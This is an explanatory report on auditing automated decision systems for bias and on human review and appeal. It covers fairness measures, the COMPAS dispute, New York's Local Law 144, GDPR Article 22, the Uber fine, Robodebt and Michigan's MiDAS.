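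### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose the vendor updates its model, and the following year the benefits office flags 640 claims from group A and 360 from group B for investigation. Investigators find serious errors in 240 of the claims from group A and 60 of those from group B. As before, 5% of each group's claims contain a serious error, which makes 400 in group A and 100 in group B. An auditor could calculate any of the following:

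| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors the office caught | 240/400 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate: share of sound claims flagged | 400/7,600 = 5.3% | 300/1,900 = 15.8% |
| Share of flagged claims with a serious error | 240/640 = 37.5% | 60/360 = 16.7% |
| Share of all claims cleared without investigation | 7,360/8,000 = 92% | 1,640/2,000 = 82% |

The office still treats the groups equally by the first measure, as it did with the old model, but the gap by the second measure has widened. An honest claimant in group B is now three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, up from about twice.

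The last row gives the impact ratio. Being cleared is the favourable outcome, so the ratio is 82% divided by 92%, or 0.89. The office therefore passes the four-fifths rule, a threshold of 0.8 with which American employers often compare such figures. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

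The system passes the four-fifths rule mainly because investigations are rare. Most people in both groups are not investigated, so even a large difference in investigation rates has little effect on the ratio between the shares left uninvestigated. If the office investigated a fifth of group B and nobody in group A, the ratio would be 80% divided by 100%, or exactly 0.8, which still passes. The rule makes more sense in hiring, where the favourable outcome is usually rare.

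So the choice of measure can determine the audit's conclusion. The false positive rate seems the best main measure for this office, since people complain of being investigated when they did nothing to deserve it. An office that worried more about fraud might prefer the share of errors caught. Either office should choose and justify its measure before it sees any results. Gerchick and colleagues describe concerns about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select whichever data or model gives the most flattering figures.

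### The claims nobody checked

The office could not fill in most of that table from its ordinary records. They show that 300 of the 1,000 claims it investigated contained a serious error, but not that there were another 200 errors among the 9,000 claims it paid without checking. Without that second number, the office cannot calculate what share of the errors it caught or exactly how many claims were sound.

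To estimate how many serious errors are among the unflagged claims, staff have to check a random sample from each group. Suppose they check 500 from group A and find 11 serious errors, or 2.2%. That suggests about 160 errors among the group's 7,360 unflagged claims. Chance greatly affects a count as small as 11, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 290. The office has therefore caught between 45% and 75% of group A's errors. The false positive rate is much more certain, at 5.2% to 5.4%, because a few hundred errors hardly change the number of sound claims. A sample this size is enough to show the gap between the groups, but the office would need a larger one to measure how well its software finds errors.

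Random checks also protect the next version of the model from biased training data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes what can happen in policing without such checks. If officers pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime, they record more crime there than elsewhere. A model trained on those records can then send officers back to the same neighbourhood. The benefits office would risk the same loop if it trained its model only on claims it had already found suspicious.

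Random checks burden people whose claims are probably sound, so the office should keep paying them during the checks. It should also mix the randomly selected claims with the flagged ones without telling investigators which is which. Otherwise investigators may look harder at the flagged claims and find more errors for that reason alone.

### The COMPAS dispute

The same disagreement about measures became public in 2016 over COMPAS, the score that a judge had seen before sentencing Eric Loomis. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method behind ProPublica's investigation. The journalists obtained scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether each faced a new charge within two years. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

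| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

The journalists based their accusation of bias on the first two rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the third row was the proper test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and a high score meant roughly the same likelihood for Black and white defendants. ProPublica answered that things look very different to a defendant whom the software wrongly classified as a future criminal.

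Both sides had calculated correctly. Their results differed because the groups had different base rates (the share of people who reoffend, whatever their score). In the ProPublica data, the base rate was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

A score can meet Northpointe's test and still fail ProPublica's when two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 510 reoffend in the first and 390 in the second. The score meets Northpointe's test because 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It also flags 60% of the people in each group who will reoffend, which is 306 people in the first group. Since those 306 are 60% of everyone flagged in that group, the score also wrongly flags 204 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 42%. In the second group, it correctly flags 234 people and wrongly flags 156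 of the 610 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 26%. The score fails ProPublica's test because these two rates differ.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score can't have the same false positive rate in both groups while also matching the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of reoffenders it flags. The exceptions are a score that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Building a better but still imperfect model can't remove the conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of inequality matters more.

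The base rates are questionable. They count people whom the police caught, and as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, records over-represent groups that the police watch more closely. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that the journalists had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in the data who should have been excluded because two years had not passed since they were scored. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which changes the figures Northpointe relied on. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the original complaint still holds.

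The incompatibility result does not explain the benefits office's unequal results, because its two groups have the same base rate. The office's software is worse at telling sound claims from faulty ones in group B. If it worked as well there as in group A, the office would need 160 investigations instead of 360 to find the same 60 errors. The false positive rate would be 5.3% in both groups, and all the other measures in the table would also be equal. An auditor who finds unequal results should therefore check the base rates before accepting that the inequality is unavoidable.

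### New York's Local Law 144

In 2021 New York City moved from studying its own software to regulating private employers. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion:

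- have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses

Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

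The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer might then have to defend itself under discrimination law.

Many tools give each candidate a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, objected in *Local Law 144* that this ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but men have the twenty highest scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if an employer interviews the top twenty candidates, all of them will be men.

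### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers about anything the students had missed. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time.

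The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because its duties apply only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can use the same product and have different obligations because one says its recruiters give the score less weight. Outsiders cannot check how much weight the score gets, so they cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

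An audit may also be missing because the employer does not use such tools, does not know about the law, is still looking for an auditor or has posted the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs.

Some employers also had good reason to keep an audit secret. A low impact ratio on a public website is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination, and no law protects employers that publish one. A year of daily fines at the top rate comes to $547,500 for a single violation, and a lawsuit could cost far more. In a companion study, auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using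 the tool. The threat of federal action has since weakened because an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

The published results suggest selective publication but do not prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, while auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is less representative of shops and warehouses.

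Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove the easiest way for employers to avoid the law. Requiring every large employer to file a short annual statement, even if it uses no such tool, would also help, because a missing statement would then be a clear breach.

### What the published audits contain

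Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and job position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This looks much worse than the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found, partly because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. The later collection was also larger.

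The data behind the ratios was often poor. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will tend to show equal treatment regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

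Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, who can usually decline to state it. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall from 40% to 27% and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's.

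Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits. In the extreme case where everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% could have been. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

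One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

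The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and methods. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing.

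The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and technical help with reviewing audits. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The small number of complaints is a poor basis for its confidence, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a key development under the law.

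### Making audits more reliable

New York's law requires an audit but leaves much of the audit's content open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Auditors also decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warns that without common standards, claims that a system has passed an audit are hard to verify.

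One remedy is a fixed list of criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors who work under the New York law, adds governance and risk assessment to the statistics that law requires. Raji, Xu and colleagues would instead narrow the question. An auditor can say more clearly whether an advertising system breaks a particular section of housing law than whether it is "biased". The narrower question seems the better starting point, since a company can have excellent governance documents and still use a tool that rejects too many women.

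When demographic data is missing, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the range of possible ratios and report separately how the tool treated people who did not answer. An organisation may also fear that collecting data on race will let race influence its decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) keeps such data on the audit side, where the scoring software cannot use it. The benefits office could go further and have a national statistics agency hold the data, match it to the flags and return only totals.

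Access is a harder problem because most New York employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's model or training data. An auditor with "black-box" access can submit cases and record the results, but cannot look inside. If the auditor also has real outcomes, they can measure a false positive rate, but they often cannot find the cause. An auditor with inside access to the benefits model could test whether changes of address produce the gap between the groups, or whether the vendor trained the model on too few claims from group B.

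Vendors resist giving auditors inside access to their systems because they fear losing trade secrets. In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors proposed a compromise in which auditors could run any test through a secure connection but could not copy the model. Researchers who study a system without the company's invitation need legal protection more than technology. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were collecting data about its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

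Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to offend a paying client. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and co-authors published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of paying auditors centrally.

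Raji, Xu and colleagues cite studies of similar problems in other industries. Car owners sought out lenient emissions testers, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory inspections found that inspectors were easier on suppliers they had visited before. Making companies change auditors regularly has had mixed results, because a new auditor has weaker ties to the client but also knows less about its systems.

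They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a common fund pay the fees. They also propose an oversight board like the one that has supervised American company auditors since the Enron scandal. The board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Canada's directive, by contrast, lets each department choose its own peer reviewers. If a national audit office chose and paid the benefits office's auditor, the auditor could publish the 15.8% without risking next year's contract.

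## Human review, appeal and repair

An auditor who publishes a false positive rate of 15.8% may get next year's model changed, but this does not help a claimant whose payment has already stopped. She needs someone to review her case who has the authority, information and time to change the result. European law has relied on this safeguard for decades. Rijo traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU adopted a broader version in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the GDPR.

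### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, as the CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, explained in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA:

- Someone or something has made a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).
- It has legal effects for the person, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of an online loan does.

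The court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might use the contract exception to justify an automatic first sift. A benefits office would normally need legal authorisation. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

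The GDPR explicitly grants the rights to human intervention, to respond and to contest the result only when an automated decision is based on a contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, it requires "suitable measures". The court held that these must include the same three rights, as well as sound statistical methods and steps to correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. A parliament therefore cannot authorise an automated benefits system without giving people a way to appeal its decisions.

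European regulators advised in 2017 that a decision remains subject to Article 22 of the GDPR if a token reviewer routinely applies the software's result. For human review to take the decision outside Article 22, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it and has to consider all the relevant data.

### When a score counts as the decision

A woman known as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused it after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision itself, because its customers decided whether to lend.

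If the CJEU had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain an automated decision to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU instead held that calculating the score is an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA therefore needed its own exception, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

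The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is surely covered, but it is debatable whether one that refuses 60 is. The benefits office's position is also debatable. Its software alone determines which 1,000 claims staff investigate, but the office could argue that an investigation is only an inquiry and not a significant effect. That argument becomes very weak if payments stop during the investigation.

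In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, partly by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that governments had dropped the weakening of Article 22 in a draft of their first compromise text. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on the wider package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Any change also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

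### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 arose from complaints by French drivers who had lost access to Uber's app and the income they earned through it. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took their complaints to CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The case moved to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

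On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the regulator, removed some of them permanently. The regulator found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

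Uber strongly disagrees with the fine, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

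The first part of this reply does not answer the complaint about temporary suspensions, because a driver who cannot work this week loses a week's income even if somebody reviews the case before the ban becomes permanent. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason, and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. But the regulator has not published a total either, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fine fits the number of people harmed. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

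An earlier case casts doubt on Uber's point about permanent deactivation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by a few drivers, mostly British, whom Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court thought their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

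By October 2026 Uber had stopped the practices the regulator objected to and appealed against the fine, but no court had given a final ruling. The money would go to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation have to sue. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action on their behalf, six years after the first complaint.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the statute now makes clear that token human review does not count. The Act permits most solely automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox says the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

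Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's summary, quotes the British regulator describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The organisation has to tell people about the decision, let them respond, involve a human if they ask, and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, since February 2026 |
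|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed unless a restriction applies |
| What an online lender shows before automating refusals | Necessity for the contract, a law, or explicit consent | An ordinary legal basis for using the data |
| What a refused applicant can do | Bring in a human, respond, contest | The same |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |

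For lenders the practical difference may be small, because European lenders can usually rely on the contract or on consent, and people who badly need a loan will consent. The British change matters more where there is no contract and nobody has asked for consent. It also relies more on individuals to challenge decisions, which protects only those who know about a decision and have the energy to dispute it. In a draft impact assessment from May, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) already reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The accompanying guidance was a draft when the office opened its consultation in March.

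### Whether reviewers catch errors

Both sets of rules depend on a human reviewer noticing when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared the oversight required by 41 policies from around the world with research on how people use automated advice. Some policies banned solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff could overrule the software, and some required the human's role to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these policies required.

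Green also argued that oversight policies can do harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a faulty system and blame the caseworker afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Green proposed that agencies first prove that the software is suitable and that their planned form of oversight works, then submit both claims to public review.

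Recent experiments mostly support his pessimism. In a 2025 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Kyra Wilson and co-authors (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates, and varied how strongly the AI's recommendations favoured one race. Without advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With severely biased advice, they followed it about 90% of the time. Wilson's participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, but those in the European study did such work for a living.

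The evidence on deference to algorithms is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal in which Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

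The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from a study of real work by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020). Staff in Allegheny County use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could form their own view because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

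In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI. An investigator who sees only that the system has flagged a case has no such advantage, and requiring her approval will not improve the decision.

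### How an empty review shows in the data

An office can help its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them the claimant's file and her reply as well as the score, and by letting them disagree with the score without having to justify it at greater length than agreement. Zana Buçinca and co-authors (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, although they liked working this way less.

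The time allowed for human review is the easiest part to check. If an investigator spends 40 seconds on each of the benefits office's 1,000 flagged claims, the whole year's review takes about 11 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work. An office that sets aside only 11 hours will not be able to provide the careful review it promises.

The log should also show how often reviewers overrule the software. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of their superiors and belief that the software was objective.

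A low override rate is not proof of a bad review, since a reviewer should rarely overrule software that is rarely wrong. The rate has to be set beside the error rate. About 700 of the benefits office's 1,000 flagged claims contain no serious error. Suppose a reviewer looks at every flag before the investigation starts and can cancel it:

| Reviewer | Flags cancelled | Sound claims among them | Claims with a serious error among them |
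|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always agrees | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Cancels at random | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Recognises mistakes | 200 | 190 | 10 |

The software is wrong 70% of the time, but the first reviewer overrules it only 1% of the time, which is close to no review at all. The other two reviewers both overrule it 20% of the time and differ only in the last two columns. To fill in those columns, the office has to investigate a random sample of the cancelled flags later. It can also slip 50 closed cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewer gets right, without putting any real claimant at risk.

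The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not expressly require them to record how often those people disagree with the software. Regulators could ask for that figure with little effort, and Poland's job centres would have learned a great deal from it.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes the human check and leaves the people affected to correct its errors. Benefit recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office recorded their income for the year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

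Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. She claims benefit only while out of work and truthfully reports no income.

To see the debt this creates, assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

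| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction | A$0 | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |
| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt is A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The error does not cancel over the year, because the scheme checked for overpayments only in the fortnights when she received benefit. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but people who move in and out of work are the ones who claim unemployment benefit.

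Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch with tax records made enquiries, often with the employer. From 2016 the department instead asked recipients to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the software used their average income. The department therefore required people to disprove debts it had not established, even though its website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

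The scheme raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of which the government collected about A$751 million. Officials had ample warning. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal put to ministers the next year indicated that the law did not need to change. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. It did not stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

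A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the cabinet about the need for legislation. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. The commission's 57 recommendations included a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, and independent scrutiny of the rules behind those decisions. The government has since made plans to put both into law.

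The government had announced in 2020 that it would refund the money. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, an average of less than A$300, before legal costs, for each of the roughly 394,000 eligible people. After the commission's findings, the lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Michigan's fraud findings

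Michigan made a similar mistake with harsher penalties. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared claims with employers' records and could decide that someone had committed fraud without human review. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, so, as with Robodebt, people wrongly appeared to have earned wages in weeks when they claimed benefits. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, and gave them ten days to answer. Those who did not reply could have to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of four times that amount and 12% interest. The state took the money from their wages and tax refunds.

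An early state review overturned 93% of 22,427 fraud findings made by software alone. The fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The agency may have sent different kinds of cases to staff, so the gap between these rates does not measure how much staff helped. Even so, an agency does not have meaningful human review if 44% of the fraud findings its staff help make are wrong.

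Michigan refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and in October the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement. Some claimants had waited nine years, and by then a number had gone bankrupt over debts they never owed.

### What an appeal needs

People in Australia and Michigan had a formal right to appeal, but appeals corrected few mistakes because the process failed at several points. An office can design its appeal process to guard against each of these failures.

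A person has to receive notice before the decision harms her, through a channel she uses. The notice should tell her that software contributed to the decision, what will happen next and how long she has to object. If she does not answer, the office should try to contact her another way. Treating silence as an admission was the central fault of MiDAS and a large part of what was wrong with Robodebt.

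She also needs to know which facts the office relied on and why they counted against her. The duty to explain a decision should cover both. The office should then have to prove its case, because it can ask an employer for fortnightly wage figures far more easily than a former waitress can find a payslip from 2012.

Deciding whether to continue payments during the appeal is harder, because continuing them costs money. Suppose each flagged claimant receives €600 a month and an investigation takes three months. If the office stops every payment, it withholds €1.26 million from the 700 people whose claims are sound. If it keeps paying, at most €540,000 goes to the 300 whose claims contain serious errors, and it can recover some of that later. In Goldberg v. Kelly, the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government could stop welfare payments, but in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) it allowed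 the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. In Mathews, the court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of a further safeguard, and the public cost. With 70% of its flags wrong, the benefits office would struggle to justify stopping payments before a hearing. An office whose flags were nearly always right would have a better argument, though it should still make exceptions for people who cannot pay their rent.

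Someone other than the original decision-maker should decide the appeal, and they should be free to depart from the score. It would be sensible for them to read the claimant's evidence before they see the score. They need to be able to reject a rule, as Carney did, as well as correct an entry.

Even a fair appeal helps only the person who brings it. Suppose the benefits office's software counts some house moves twice, wrongly flagging 400 people, and 20 of them appeal. Even if all 20 win, the other 380 remain flagged. The office should treat the first successful appeal as evidence of a possible fault, search its logs for every claim with the same duplicated entry, recalculate the scores and write to everyone whose result changes. It should return any money without waiting for them to apply, because people who did not appeal are unlikely to fill in a claim form either. Where the office has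 deleted the records it needs, it should resolve the doubt in the claimant's favour.

An outside body needs the power to make an agency correct an error for everyone affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from using the same calculation on thousands of others. A better rule would require an agency that loses a case over its method either to appeal publicly or to apply the ruling to everyone affected, and to report to an ombudsman how many people it has repaid.

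## Enforcing the duties: laws, regulators and penalties

A duty binds an organisation only if somebody can act when the organisation ignores it and the organisation then stands to lose something it values. Australia's government, for example, kept Robodebt running for years after a tribunal member ruled against its method.

### Six routes of enforcement

| Route | Who can start it | What it can cost the offender |
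|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Senior officials or a central department | Refusal of permission to launch, staff discipline |
| Procurement conditions | The agency that signed the contract | Withheld payment, cancellation |
| Statute with a regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a system |
| Private lawsuit | People harmed, alone or as a group | Compensation, legal fees, disclosure of internal records |
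| Court review of a public body | People affected and, in some countries, campaign groups | Loss of the decision or the whole scheme, usually little money |
| Legislative or press scrutiny | Members of parliament, journalists | Hearings, embarrassment, sometimes a job |

An internal policy such as Canada's directive needs no vote in parliament, so a government can adopt it quickly. But nobody outside the government can enforce it, and the officials who wrote it can overlook a breach.

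A contract can bind a vendor that no statute covers, though usually only the agency can enforce it. Vendors have reason to doubt that an agency would cancel, because it may lose the software it needs to pay next month's benefits.

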